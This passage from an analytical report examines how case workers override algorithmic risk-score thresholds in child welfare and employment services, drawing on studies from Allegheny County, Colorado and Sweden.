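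Two figures for how often supervisors overrode mandatory screen-ins seem to conflict. A footnote in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives a "concurrence rate" of 61% for mandatory screen-ins between December 2016 and November 2018, which suggests that staff departed from the default in 39% of cases. Chouldechova and colleagues, using data from the first year, report that supervisors overrode nearly one in four.

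Neither source explains the gap. Overrides could have become more common after the first year, but the increase would have had to be very large. If the two years were equally busy, a rate of about 24% in the first and 39% over both implies roughly 54% in the second.

A difference in counting is more likely. When somebody reports a family that already has an active case, the screener passes the report to the family's caseworker, so the county neither opens a new investigation nor closes the matter. Chouldechova and colleagues count these reports separately, along with those still awaiting a decision. If the county's 61% includes only reports that led to a new investigation, about 61 of every 100 mandatory screen-ins led to one, about 24 ended in an override, and the remaining 15 or so involved active cases or were awaiting a decision. One screener told Hornby Zeller Associates that "active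 cases are always high or mandatory", which would explain why so many mandatory screen-ins involved them. Others objected to active cases getting mandatory scores at all.

If this reconstruction is right, one in four is the better measure of disagreement. The rate also varied between supervisors, so whether a high-scoring family faced an investigation depended partly on who was on duty.

Staff often made these overrides because of facts that no threshold could have taken into account. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, watched and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny. In one case, staff thought a score was high mainly because the tool had counted the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. They saw no other sign of immediate danger, so they overrode the score. In other cases,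 screeners attributed a high score to feuding parents who kept reporting each other. Raising the cut-off to avoid these investigations would also have closed reports about families with the same scores and real problems. Staff can use overrides to account for facts about one family, but a fault that affects most cases near the cut-off is a reason to move the cut-off.

### Permission and reasons in Sweden

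The Swedish employment service's rules for overriding its tool depended on the direction of the move. Until April 2023, a case worker who wanted to move someone into job search assistance, the coaching provided by private companies, needed a committee's approval. A case worker who wanted to move someone out of it had to record a reason. Moves between searching alone and intensive support required neither.

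Rambjer's data for 2022 show what case workers did under each rule.

| Tool's recommendation | Ended up searching alone | Ended up in job search assistance | Ended up in intensive support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone (118,818) | 107,865 | 0 (committee) | 10,953 (no condition) |
| Job search assistance (7,068) | 2,798 (reason) | 2,262 | 2,008 (reason) |
| Intensive support (5,477) | 4,034 (no condition) | 0 (committee) | 1,443 |

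Case workers departed from none of more than 124,000 recommendations where doing so required a committee. Having to give a reason discouraged case workers much less. They departed from 68% of the recommendations for job search assistance, although the service strongly advised them not to. They departed from nearly three quarters of the recommendations for intensive support, but only 9% of the recommendations that job seekers search alone.

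These counts are inexact because the service kept no single record of what each case worker decided. Rambjer inferred the decisions, mostly from whether the jobseeker started a programme within three months. If a case worker agreed that somebody needed intensive support but the person found a job before it began, the case could be wrongly counted as an override. Case workers therefore probably departed from intensive support less often than the counts indicate. The zeros are also inferred, though one would expect them given the committee rule.

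Rambjer's average deviation rate of 13.5% counts only moves between searching alone and any kind of programme. Including the 2,008 moves from job search assistance to intensive support raises the rate to 15% of recommendations.

Some overrides have little to do with the threshold, judging by the reasons case workers recorded. They typed most of these as free text, which Rambjer read and classified by hand. Among jobseekers whom case workers moved from a recommendation of job search assistance to searching alone, 1,164 already had some work or would start a job soon, 448 sat on a company's board, and 295 were getting help from an organisation run by employers and unions. The service's guidelines listed all of these as grounds for ineligibility. Another 195 had declined the offer. Case workers wrote in only 502 cases that the jobseeker had good chances of finding work, which is the only one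 of these reasons that contradicts the tool's estimate.

In most of these cases, then, the case worker was applying a rule that the tool didn't include. The service could have avoided many of the overrides by checking eligibility before it displayed a recommendation. An agency that treats every override as a disagreement with the threshold might change a threshold that nobody had objected to.

The service also made it easier for case workers to agree with the tool, in a way that doesn't appear in its rules on overrides. Berman and colleagues report that the service's software generated the wording of each decision for the jobseeker, and that the service told case workers not to change it. A case worker who followed the tool therefore had an explanation ready to send.

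### Burdens that run one way

Both agencies made some overrides harder than others. In Allegheny, it was harder for supervisors to override the threshold when they wanted to close a high-scoring report. In Sweden, it was hardest for case workers when they wanted to give somebody a place with a private company at the service's expense.

A UK Home Office tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which suggests cases for immigration officials to act on, has a similar imbalance. According to training manuals that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024, an official who rejects a suggestion has to explain why in writing, while one who accepts it only has to click a button. Spanish police have worked under a stricter rule with VioGén, a system that estimates the danger to victims of violence by a partner or former partner. Officers could raise the risk level it calculated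 but not lower it.

A rule that lets case workers override recommendations in only one direction changes the number of investigations even if the threshold stays the same. Suppose the county's case workers disagree with a tenth of the recommendations in each direction, so they want to close 20 of the 200 flagged reports and investigate 80 of the 800 unflagged ones. If they may do both, the county has 260 investigations. If they may only add investigations, it has 280, and if they may only cancel them, it has 180, which is 100 fewer.

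If an agency used the cost rule to set its threshold, making it harder to lower an alarm than to raise one counts the harm of a missed case twice. Agencies usually defend such rules as caution, because a missed child or a murdered woman is much worse than an unnecessary visit, but the threshold already includes that judgement. With the 10% threshold and a k of 0.5 for closing a report, case workers close flagged reports only below 5%, as if a missed child were 19 times as bad as a needless investigation, rather than the 9 times the county chose.

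A better argument for a burden is that it filters out weak disagreements. A case worker who thinks a flagged report has a 9% risk gains almost nothing by closing it, and could easily have mistaken an 11% risk for 9%. One who is sure the report concerns the wrong family has a good reason to fill in the form. A small burden therefore prevents many trivial overrides and few important ones, at least when the default is not itself a serious mistake. However, this argument supports the same small burden in both directions and does not justify the rules in Spain or the UK.

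Requiring explanations for only one kind of decision also limits what an agency learns. The Swedish service learned why case workers rejected job search assistance but not why they accepted it, and some may have accepted it without thinking. It could have asked for a one-sentence explanation in a random sample of all cases, which would have taken less staff time and covered both kinds of decision.

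### Changing the answers instead

A case worker who can't override a recommendation, or doesn't want to explain an override, may be able to change the information behind it. Agencies often want them to do this. Swedish jobseekers filled in their own details when they registered, and 72% of those at the central offices got their first score then. A case worker first met them later, typically after ten days, and could correct the details and rerun the tool if something new came up. Rambjer reports that 5% of these first-meeting runs changed the recommendation. Some changed the score by up to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

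After a correction, the tool applied the official threshold to more accurate information. An override would have left the wrong information in the file for the tool to use again at the next follow-up. The case worker also did not need to ask the committee, because the new recommendation came from the tool. This created a temptation to misuse corrections, since rerunning the tool was the only way a case worker acting alone could get somebody into job search assistance against the first recommendation. Rambjer presents no evidence that anyone did so, and case workers could not easily have known which answer to change because they could not see the score.

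A change is legitimate if the case worker would also have made it had it moved the score the other way. A case worker who corrects a jobseeker's recorded education only when the correction opens a place on a programme fails this test, even if every correction is accurate. An agency can look for this pattern by comparing scores before and after each change. Honest corrections should move cases across the threshold in both directions, so a case worker whose corrections nearly always move them in the same direction may be steering the result.

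Allegheny's call screeners reran their tool to understand its scores. Kawakami and colleagues found that most screeners knew very little about how the tool worked, so they experimented. A screener might leave one family member out, note the score, then put the person back and compare. Some also bet informally on the score before running the tool. The county had deliberately told them little about the model so that they could not manipulate it, but this secrecy gave them a reason to make the kind of small changes to the inputs that it was meant to prevent.

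The screeners had been more confident in the 2017 survey by Hornby Zeller Associates, in which 89% agreed that they understood the data behind the score. The later interviews probably reflect their understanding more accurately, since people often say they understand something until they have to explain it. The county had also replaced the model between the survey and the interviews.

Screeners had limited room to manipulate the tool, which takes most of its information from stored records. Kawakami and colleagues note that a screener could not change much of this information without making the file less accurate. One screener wanted an official way to test what the score would be if a fact were removed. A practice mode that saved nothing to the family's file would have allowed this without risking a false record.

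Screeners rate each report for risk and safety on two three-point scales before they see the score, and the county's software then locks both ratings. One screener asked the county to remove the lock so that staff could adjust their recommendations later. The lock preserves a record of what the screener thought before the tool could influence it. Without it, a screener could raise the ratings to match a high score, and the disagreement would never be recorded as an override.

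Case workers can influence a score more easily when it comes from a questionnaire than when it comes from stored records. Many American homelessness services have used the VI-SPDAT, an interview about health, safety and housing history that produces a score used to decide who gets which kind of help. An interviewer who knows the cut-off could explain a question more fully, or ask it again, until a client who seems desperate has enough points. The later answers might be more truthful than the first ones, because people are often reluctant to tell a stranger about addiction or abuse. But a client whose interviewer reads each question only once would then lose a place to somebody with the same needs and a more persistent interviewer.

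### Overrides as a limited budget

A case worker may have to ration overrides, although the discussion above treats each one as a separate choice. A supervisor who accepts two unusual requests in a week might question the tenth, and moving one family into scarce housing uses a place that another family could have had the next week. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models this as a fixed number of overrides that a case worker can use over a fixed number of periods.

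In each period of the model, two households compete for one place. The official policy gives it to the household that is worse off. The case worker can see how much each would benefit, and can override the policy to give the place to the other household. The gain from an override is the difference between the two benefits. If the worse-off household would also benefit more, there is nothing to gain and the case worker follows the policy. This happens half the time if the two households' benefits vary in the same way.

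The best rule is to override now if the gain is larger than the value of saving the override for later. This value plays the same role as k in the departure-cost formula, except that it changes over time. It falls as the end of the period approaches, because fewer chances remain to use the override. It is also lower when the case worker has many overrides left, because using one then makes little difference.

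The shortest interesting example gives a case worker one override to use within two weeks. Suppose a place would give households an average of 100 extra days in stable housing, and the benefits follow an exponential distribution, with small benefits common and large ones increasingly rare. An override gains nothing half the time and an average of 100 days otherwise, so saving it for the second week is worth 50 days. The case worker should therefore override in the first week only for a gain of more than 50 days, which has a probability of about 30%. In the second week, any gain is enough because there is no reason to save the override.

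In this example, following this rule gains about 80 days on average, compared with 75 for using the override at the first opportunity, however small the gain. Patience therefore adds only about 5 days, and even a case worker who could foresee both weeks would gain only 87.5 days on average.

If the average benefit were 10 days instead of 100, the case worker would override in the first week for any gain above 5 days, and the probability would still be about 30%. The main theorem of Pokharel and colleagues generalises this result to any number of remaining periods and overrides. Multiplying all the benefits by the same number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change how often the best rule uses an override. That frequency depends on the shape of the distribution, above all on how rare and how large the exceptional cases are.

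A simplified example shows why. Suppose an override gains nothing half the time and 10 days otherwise. Saving it for later is worth 5 days on average, so the case worker should use it the first time it would gain 10. Now suppose that nine out of ten worthwhile overrides gain 2 days and the tenth gains 82. Worthwhile overrides still gain 10 days on average, and a saved override is still worth 5, so in the first week the case worker should pass up the 2-day gains and use the override only to gain 82. The chance of an override in the first week falls from 50% to 5%.

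Pokharel and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of their two-period case. The best rule used the override in the first period less than 1% of the time when benefits were extremely uneven, and about 34% of the time when they were nearly equal. In a simulation with five overrides and 20 periods, most overrides came near the end when the distribution included rare, very large benefits. Without such benefits, the rate of overrides was nearly constant.

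A hotline may be closer to the uneven case, because most disagreements between a screener and the tool probably matter little, but overriding the tool in a few cases may save a child's life. If screeners had a limited number of overrides, they should be reluctant to use them on minor disagreements. But an agency would do better not to limit overrides towards investigation, since a screener who had run out could not send the next emergency to investigation.

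Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with real decisions using records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Case workers placed each household either in an emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which offers more support and has fewer places. The case workers had no scoring tool in those years, so the researchers trained a small decision tree on 34 facts about each household to reconstruct the usual placement. They counted every placement that differed from the tree's prediction as an override.

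The direction of case workers' departures from the tree's predictions followed the supply of places. When more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week (4.4 more, one standard deviation), the odds that a case worker would put a household in a shelter against the tree's prediction were 19% lower. The odds that a case worker would put a household in transitional housing against the prediction were 10% higher, although this result is statistically weak. When more households had left the shelters, case workers departed from the predictions towards shelters more often and towards transitional housing less often. The total rate of departures hardly changed with the number of exits from either type of housing.

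The odds of a departure also varied by day and month. They were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 24% lower at weekends. They were 41% lower in December than in October, when the federal financial year begins.

Pokharel and colleagues could not observe how much any household would have gained, so they could not test whether case workers followed the best rule. They treat the link with free places only as a check that the data are consistent with the model, since any theory in which scarcity affects discretion would predict it. The Monday peak could come from staffing. If difficult cases wait over the weekend for a full team, more of Monday's households may need an unusual placement. The data can't distinguish this from case workers using their overrides early.

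The size of the calendar pattern is another reason it only weakly supports the model. Pokharel and colleagues associate heavier early use of overrides with evenly spread benefits, but in their two-period simulations, only the distribution with nearly equal benefits led to more overrides in the first period than in the second, by about 34% to 33%. A difference as large as the one between October and December in St. Louis probably has some other cause.

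The case workers in St. Louis did not override recommendations in the ordinary sense. They never saw the decision tree's predictions, which were made later, so they faced no consequences for going against them. Some of the "overrides" may only be cases that a small tree got wrong. The results changed little with simpler or more complex trees, but even a perfect tree would describe only the case workers' own habits. A stronger test would need an agency that displays a recommendation, records each override and has a real limit on the number of overrides.

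The model assumes that such a limit exists and that the benefits in one period don't depend on those in another. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that decision-support systems should help case workers judge when to use an override as well as which cases merit one. This could increase the total benefit, but it would be hard to explain to the people affected. A family with a moderately strong case might be refused in October because a stronger one could still appear, while a family with an identical case gets the place the following September because the year is almost over.

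## How closely case workers follow thresholds

Swedish case workers matched their tool's recommendation in 86.5% of the decisions that Rambjer studied, counting only the choice between searching alone and joining any kind of programme. Most of this agreement would have occurred even without any trust in the tool, because the tool recommended that 91% of jobseekers search alone and case workers left 87.4% of all jobseekers to do so. A case worker who ignored the recommendations and chose 87.4% of jobseekers at random to search alone would still have agreed with the tool about 81% of the time (0.91 × 0.874 + 0.09 × 0.126).

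Agreement is the share of decisions that match the tool's output. Reliance is how much a decision changes because of what the system shows, and it can be high even when agreement is low. For example, a screener puzzled by a score of only 3% for a report to the county's hotline might go back to the file, find that a man with a conviction for assault has just moved in, and send an investigator. This decision contradicts the score, but the screener might not have made it without seeing the score. Agreement can also occur without reliance. If a long history of neglect affects both the screener's decisions and the model's scores, the two will agree about most families even if the screener never sees a score.

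The effect of seeing a score also differs from the effect of crossing a threshold. Suppose that before the county had a tool, it investigated half of the reports that would have scored close to 20%. With the tool, screeners investigate 45% of the reports just below the threshold and 55% of those just above it. Crossing the threshold raises the chance of an investigation by ten percentage points, yet the tool hasn't changed the total number of investigations in this range. If screeners saw only a number, and gave it slightly more weight the higher it was, the tool could change many decisions without a jump in the investigation rate at any score.

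To measure reliance, researchers need cases that are alike except for what the case worker saw. They can show the score for a random selection of cases to measure the effect of the tool as a whole. They can also use a software fault that displayed wrong scores, provided that the fault did not mainly affect certain kinds of family. To isolate the effect of the threshold, they can compare cases just above and just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. If the threshold is 20%, families who score 19.9% and 20.1% are practically the same, so a jump in investigations between them must come from the label or default attached to the threshold. The result applies only to cases near that threshold.

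### When the displayed score was wrong

The software fault in Allegheny County's tool lasted until February 2019. Database queries wrongly returned zeros for some facts about families, so the screen often showed a different score from the one the model should have produced. Call screeners didn't know about the fault, but they could still look up the correct records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with corrected ones for 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 on which staff had a choice.

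Staff investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool's launch in August 2016, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among reports with a corrected placement score of 18 or more, the level at which investigation became the default. Staff still used their own judgment. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the screen marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake.

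Screeners also noticed many scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they referred for investigation almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the underestimated reports they received, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the screeners' concern was justified.

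The study is less informative about the threshold. Staff investigated reports that should have been mandatory at about the same rate whether or not the screen showed the mandatory label, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. This suggests that the label did not affect whether these families were investigated, but the sharp rise in investigations in the month of the launch suggests that it did. The fault replaced counts with zeros, so it may have lowered scores most for families with long records, whom screeners would have been more likely to investigate anyway. In that case, the families with and without the label were not alike, and their similar rates of investigation could hide an effect of the label.

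*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) examines whether screeners' experience affected how closely they followed the displayed score. It covers 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019 and 76 screeners: 11 senior staff who had done the job before the tool existed, 16 regular staff hired later and 49 temporary staff. Among reports with similar allegations and families, each extra point on the score was associated with a higher chance of an investigation, by 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners and 1.1 for the newer regular staff. Across the whole scale, that adds up to 15 percentage points for the senior group and 21 for the newer one.

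Senior screeners sent more reports to investigators than newer screeners did at nearly every score. By these estimates, newer screeners were about 8 percentage points less likely to send on a report that scored 5, but only 4 points less likely to send on one that scored 20. People who learn the job with a score on the screen may well give it more weight. The study doesn't show that this made their decisions worse, because it had no reliable measure of which children were in danger. It also found no difference by experience in how well screeners compensated for the faulty scores.

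Cheng and Chouldechova report that once a case passed the mandatory threshold, the exact score no longer had a statistically significant link with the decision. The estimated link was stronger above the threshold (2.3 percentage points per score point) than below it (0.9), but it was not significant because there were only 1,494 mandatory reports, with three possible scores (18, 19 and 20). The exact score may therefore still have mattered above the threshold, and the result does not establish that staff reacted only to the mandatory label.

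Their tables also show that agreement can rise without any clear change in how much screeners rely on the tool. For reports about Black and White children, the link between score and decision rose from 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points per score point after the county repaired the fault. Screeners may have come to trust the tool more, but two changes would also have brought the scores closer to what screeners would have decided without them. The repaired scores matched the records that screeners were reading, and the second version of the model, introduced two months before the repair, took the current allegations into account.

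The fault also affected comparisons by race. Before the repair, staff were 3.5 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about Black children than one about White children with the same displayed score. The gap almost disappeared once Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for which scores were too high or too low. After the repair, the gap was 5.5 points, but 0.7 when they compared reports with similar allegations and families. This second comparison treats differences in allegations as legitimate, so it hides any bias that arises if teachers or neighbours report Black families for things they would overlook in White families.

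De-Arteaga and colleagues found only slight changes in investigation rates by race after the launch. Rittenhouse and colleagues later found a narrower gap, using a different comparison.

### Better decisions without closer agreement

The strongest evidence on reliance comes from the randomised trial in a large Colorado county described in *Better Together*. From November 2020 to March 2022, teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. The researchers randomly assigned households to a group whose scores the teams could see or a group whose scores were hidden. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group. The trial covered 4,681 children on 2,832 reports, and about 170 workers took part.

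For households in the first group, the screen showed each child's score from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest most prominently. It also showed the predicted chance of removal from home within two years, which was 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The software set no default, and the teams didn't have to open the tool. According to their notes, they consulted the score in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

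Teams investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they had the score. Without it, they investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate, and seeing the score hardly changed this. Anyone who measured only how often decisions agreed with the score would have concluded that the tool had no influence.

The children's later hospital records suggest otherwise. The researchers built a harm index from six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, such as those for injuries and exposure to drugs. Its unit is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much children differ from one another.

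| Outcome | Without the score | Change with access to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Harm index, all children | 0 (by definition) | 0.05 SD lower |
| Injury-related hospital visits per child | 0.17 | 0.03 lower (21%) |
| Children in the worst 1% on the harm index | 1.5% | 0.9 points lower |
| Harm index, children whose reports were closed | 0.00 | 0.06 SD lower |
| Investigated children found to be injured | 6% | 5 points higher |

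The last two rows suggest that the teams sorted reports better with the score. Children whose reports they closed went on to suffer less harm, and investigators found injuries more often among the children they visited. The evidence is encouraging but not overwhelming. The main result has a p-value of 0.046, meaning that if the tool did nothing, a difference this large would occur by chance in slightly fewer than one in 20 such trials. For injuries alone, the p-value is 0.068. The researchers had not planned the comparison of the worst 1% in advance, and they found no clear effect on repeat reports or removals from home.

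The researchers suspect that the score saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. When teams saw the score, their notes were about four percentage points more likely to mention custody or other children, and more likely by about the same amount to contain words such as "new" or "prior". The benefits occurred almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. But a statistical model could barely predict from the notes whether a team had seen a score, so the overall change in discussion was subtle. The researchers also cannot rule out that any score, high or low, would have led teams to reconsider the case in the same way, which would mean that moving a threshold would have little effect in this county.

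The trial also allowed a rough test of a mandatory threshold. Among children with the top score of 20 whose reports the teams closed, later harm was almost 0.6 SD above average when the teams had worked without the score. A rule requiring an investigation at 20 might have helped these children. When teams could see the score, later harm in the corresponding group was only about 0.1 SD above average, so there was much less harm for a mandatory rule to prevent. The difference between the two groups is uncertain (p = 0.070), and the test doesn't measure how much an investigation would have helped these children.

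In another exercise, the researchers estimated what would have happened if the tool alone had sent the 30% of children with the highest risk scores for investigation. Even under assumptions that favoured the tool, the estimated harm to children was slightly higher than with workers who could see the score, though the difference was within the margin of error. The tool alone would have sent more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than the workers did. These results support keeping people involved, but they don't prove that workers protected children better than a strict threshold would have.

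Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children in the lower-scoring half than other children with similarly low scores. With the score, the rates were similar. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of this change is very uncertain. An earlier draft also reported a highly significant reduction in health disparities between groups, but the 2026 version corrects an error in the test, and the reduction is no longer distinguishable from zero.

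### Scores in the middle

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 team meetings in another Colorado county, Douglas County, recorded soon after it introduced a similar tool. The teams discussed 207 reports, and the county randomly chose which teams could see the scores. Teams with access discussed each report and reached a view before opening the score, then took the score into account in the final decision.

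Workers never questioned a score that matched their view. They noted the agreement and moved on. Scores in the middle of the scale annoyed them. One team that couldn't decide whether a report justified an investigation opened the tool and saw an 8, which didn't help. A worker in another meeting called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and someone else described such scores as useless.

The screen also showed what share of children at each score had later been removed from home. A team could have agreed, for instance, to lean towards investigation when that share was above 10%, but no team did. The workers had no single effective threshold. They treated very high and very low scores as informative, but not scores in the middle. Yet middling scores often accompany cases the team is unsure about, where advice would help most. A threshold at 12 would have turned a neutral score into a recommendation,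 although the evidence behind it would have been just as weak.

When a score contradicted the team's view, workers usually explained it away. They attributed high scores to old allegations that the agency had already investigated, and low scores to a lack of history. Many of these explanations were reasonable, because the tool didn't use the current report. In one case, a child had been injured in an altercation with the mother, and a worker pointed out that without the family's earlier records the tool would have given the case a score of 1. Other explanations were guesses. Workers assumed that parents' criminal records raised the score, but the model didn't include them.

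Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports on which a score changed the decision, and in both a high score led the team to take more action. In one, the team had decided to close an allegation of physical abuse but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. In the other, the child already had an open report, and after seeing a score of 20, the team decided to alert the colleagues handling that report to the new allegation of sexual abuse.

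They also found no statistical link between scores and decisions, but the sample was too small to rule one out. Their estimate is compatible with the odds of an investigation being three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. The Colorado trial shows that a tool can improve decisions without any such link. Transcripts capture only what people say aloud, so they would not show that a worker had silently deferred to a score of 17. The recordings are better evidence of how workers reason with scores than of how often scores change their minds.

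### Either side of a colour change

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a threshold more directly. Vaithianathan also helped build the Allegheny tool. Their data come from a large county in the western United States that launched a tool with scores from 1 to 20 in December 2021. The screen showed each score in one of five categories, from "very low" to "very high", with colours from green to red. The county chose not to tell teams what to do in each category.

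Because of a limitation in the county's software, only teams meeting in the morning could see the score. This resembles an experiment, but morning and afternoon reports differed. Afternoon teams, for example, handled more allegations of neglect and drug use. The researchers wanted to compare the gap between morning and afternoon decisions before and after the launch, which would have removed any constant difference. But the timestamps were unreliable, so the researchers couldn't separate the two sessions before the launch.

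They conclude that the tool slightly reduced investigations of low-risk reports, moved some cases from formal investigation to a less intrusive assessment, and had less effect over time. Their tables only partly support this. Across all 12,243 post-launch records with a known session, teams took action on 48% of morning records and 37% of afternoon records. In the smaller sample of 6,845 records they used for their main models, the tool was associated with less action. The table below combines the estimates from the models with the most controls.

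| Risk category | Any investigation or assessment | Formal investigation | Less intrusive assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | −1.8 points | +6.2 | −8.0 |
| Low | −9.1 | −1.4 | −7.7 |
| Medium | −8.6 | +5.6 | −14.2 |
| High | −4.2 | +5.7 | −9.9 |
| Very high | −1.7 | +0.6 | −2.2 |

The first column fits the claim that teams took less action on low-risk reports. The other two columns don't fit the claim about the less intrusive track, which received fewer cases in every category. Formal investigations became more common for very-low-risk reports. Many of these estimates are imprecise and change with the choice of controls, so the study gives little reason to believe the tool made the county's response gentler.

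Haim and Vaithianathan also compared reports on either side of each colour change. They found no effect at most boundaries. Teams were more likely to act, and to choose a formal investigation, when a report moved from orange ("high") to red ("very high"). Moving from "very low" to "low" unexpectedly made action less likely.

The effect at the red boundary is plausible. It would mean that the colour influenced teams beyond the risk it represented, even though nobody had told them what red required. But the researchers tested four boundaries and two kinds of decision, so a few apparent effects could be chance, and the result at the lowest boundary makes no sense as a response to a warning. They also had to include reports fairly far from each boundary, up to 0.10 on either side on the model's raw scale of 0 to 1, although the "low" band is only 0.15 wide. Repeating the analysis for afternoon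 teams, who saw no colours, would be a useful check, because the colours could not have caused a similar jump there.

The tool's overall effects seemed to fade even as teams opened it more often. Workers may have learned to anticipate the scores, or they may have opened the tool out of habit and ignored what it showed. An agency that tracked only how often staff opened the tool would have concluded that its influence was growing.

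### Departures that lowered employment

Employment services have tested similar tools with mixed success. Rambjer cites a 2006 study by Behncke and colleagues in which randomly chosen case workers received programme recommendations. Their jobseekers did no better than others, because the case workers mostly didn't follow the recommendations. Rambjer also cites a 2024 study by Ernst and colleagues on how risk scores affected access to job-search help in Flanders, but notes that it didn't account for case workers' influence on the outcomes.

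Her own study of Sweden covers 130,705 decisions by 892 case workers at the service's central offices in 2022. Jobseekers booked a time for a remote meeting but couldn't choose whom they met, so each case worker saw a practically random selection of jobseekers. The case workers also didn't coach jobseekers or check their job applications themselves. If one case worker's jobseekers did better than another's over many meetings, the likely reason was therefore the case workers' decisions.

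Rambjer first tested whether case workers directed help to the jobseekers least likely to find work alone, by checking how many of those left to search alone found full-time work within six months. The share was 56.5%, and following the tool strictly would have produced almost the same figure, 56.6%. But case workers left only 87.4% of jobseekers to search alone, while the tool would have left 91%, so the smaller group chosen by case workers should have done better. When Rambjer compared case workers with the tool at the same share of jobseekers left to search alone, case workers did 1.3 percentage points worse on average, and only 20% of them did better than the tool.

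This comparison requires knowing how people sent to a programme would have done without it. To estimate this, Rambjer took everyone who scored above a certain level and compared case workers who left different shares of that group to search alone. She then extended the trend to a hypothetical case worker who left the whole group to search alone. Since jobseekers met case workers practically at random, that case worker's results would show how the whole group would have done without a programme. Some real case workers left as many as 97% of all their jobseekers to search alone, so she didn't have to extend the trend far.

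Choosing at random would have done 1.8 points worse than the tool. Case workers were therefore about half a point better than chance. (One sentence in the paper says they were half a point worse, but its table and the other figures show the opposite.)

The service's own thresholds also reduced accuracy. Ranking jobseekers by their original scores would have beaten random choice by 2.8 points. The service instead set higher thresholds for longer unemployment, which moved places from newly unemployed people with poor prospects to people who had been unemployed for longer. This cut the advantage over random choice by about a third, to 1.8 points. Only about 5% of case workers did better than the original ranking.

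If case workers had accepted this loss to help people who would benefit more from a programme, total employment should have risen. Rambjer compared jobseekers who happened to meet case workers who often departed from the tool with those whose case workers rarely did. Relative to never departing, the average departure rate of 13.5% lowered full-time employment within six months by about 1.4 percentage points. It also lowered earnings by about 3% over both six and twelve months. The effect on employment after twelve months was about half as large and could be zero.

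People in a programme have less time to look for jobs, so sending more jobseekers to programmes could lower employment for a while even if it helps later. But Rambjer found that most of the loss came from which people case workers sent, not how many. She could not follow jobseekers long enough to detect benefits that take more than a year to appear.

Poor judgement about jobseekers' prospects is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When case workers let people search alone against the tool's advice because they expected them to find work, those people found work 6.8 percentage points more often than average. People whom case workers excused because they didn't want to join a programme found work 32 points less often. Respecting a refusal may be humane, but it is a poor reason to depart from the tool if the aim is to get people into work. Case workers gave reasons only for departures from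 one kind of recommendation, so Rambjer could not check most departures in this way.

Case workers' departures from the tool's recommendations also changed who got help. The tool recommended programmes to 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of people born in Sweden. By Rambjer's measure, this gap was larger than the two groups' prospects justified. Case workers assigned 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of Swedish-born people to programmes. They narrowed the gap mostly by sending more Swedish-born jobseekers, and employment in that group fell. Rambjer found no clear effect on immigrants' employment.

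### Why the results differ

Swedish case workers saw a category, while the Colorado teams saw a numerical score. A worker who sees a score can recognise that a case is borderline and give the score little weight, as the Douglas County teams did with scores in the middle of the scale. Swedish case workers couldn't do this, which may be one reason so few of their departures from the tool improved on it. Nobody has tested this by showing some case workers in the same agency a number and others a category.

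Case workers also follow a score more closely when it sets a default. In Allegheny, where closing a high-scoring report required a supervisor's approval, the investigation rate for such reports rose by 13 percentage points. In the Colorado trial, where the score was only advice, high-scoring children were no more likely to face an investigation than before. The two counties differ in other ways, so the default may explain only part of the gap. An agency could measure the default's effect by applying it to a random half of cases close to the cut-off and showing case workers the scores for all of them.

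People may treat similar cases differently even when they are given a default. Cheng and Chouldechova cite a study by Albright of judges in Kentucky, where the rules recommended release without money bail for defendants at moderate risk. Judges overrode that default more often for Black defendants than for White defendants with similar risk.

Hotline screeners probably owed much of their success to information the tool lacked. They knew what the caller had said, and because the Colorado models excluded the current report by design, workers there knew exactly what the tool was missing. Allegheny's screeners could also check the records behind a wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that experience from before the tool helped them too, but this seems less likely now, since in later results newer screeners compensated for the errors just as well. Access to the full file may matter more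 than years in the job. Swedish case workers also had information the model lacked, such as how motivated a jobseeker seemed in meetings, but this may be a poorer guide to the outcome than a description of a child's injuries.

Finally, workers may have goals that the tool's score doesn't reflect. The American tools predict removal from home, while screeners decide whether an allegation meets the legal standard and whether a visit would help. In the Colorado trial, 30% of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year, so another might have achieved little. Workers may also want to correct unfairness they see in the tool. Haim and Vaithianathan cite interviews by Cheng and colleagues (2022) that suggest front-line staff may deliberately reduce its effects.

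If researchers judge such decisions only by how well they match the tool's prediction, decisions made for any other goal look like mistakes. The Colorado trial avoided this problem by measuring harm in hospital records, which were not available to the workers or the model. In Sweden, a different goal could explain why case workers gave fewer places to the people with the worst prospects. It would explain the fall in employment only if that goal was something other than employment, such as respecting jobseekers' wishes or applying eligibility rules.

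## When the law treats a threshold as the decision

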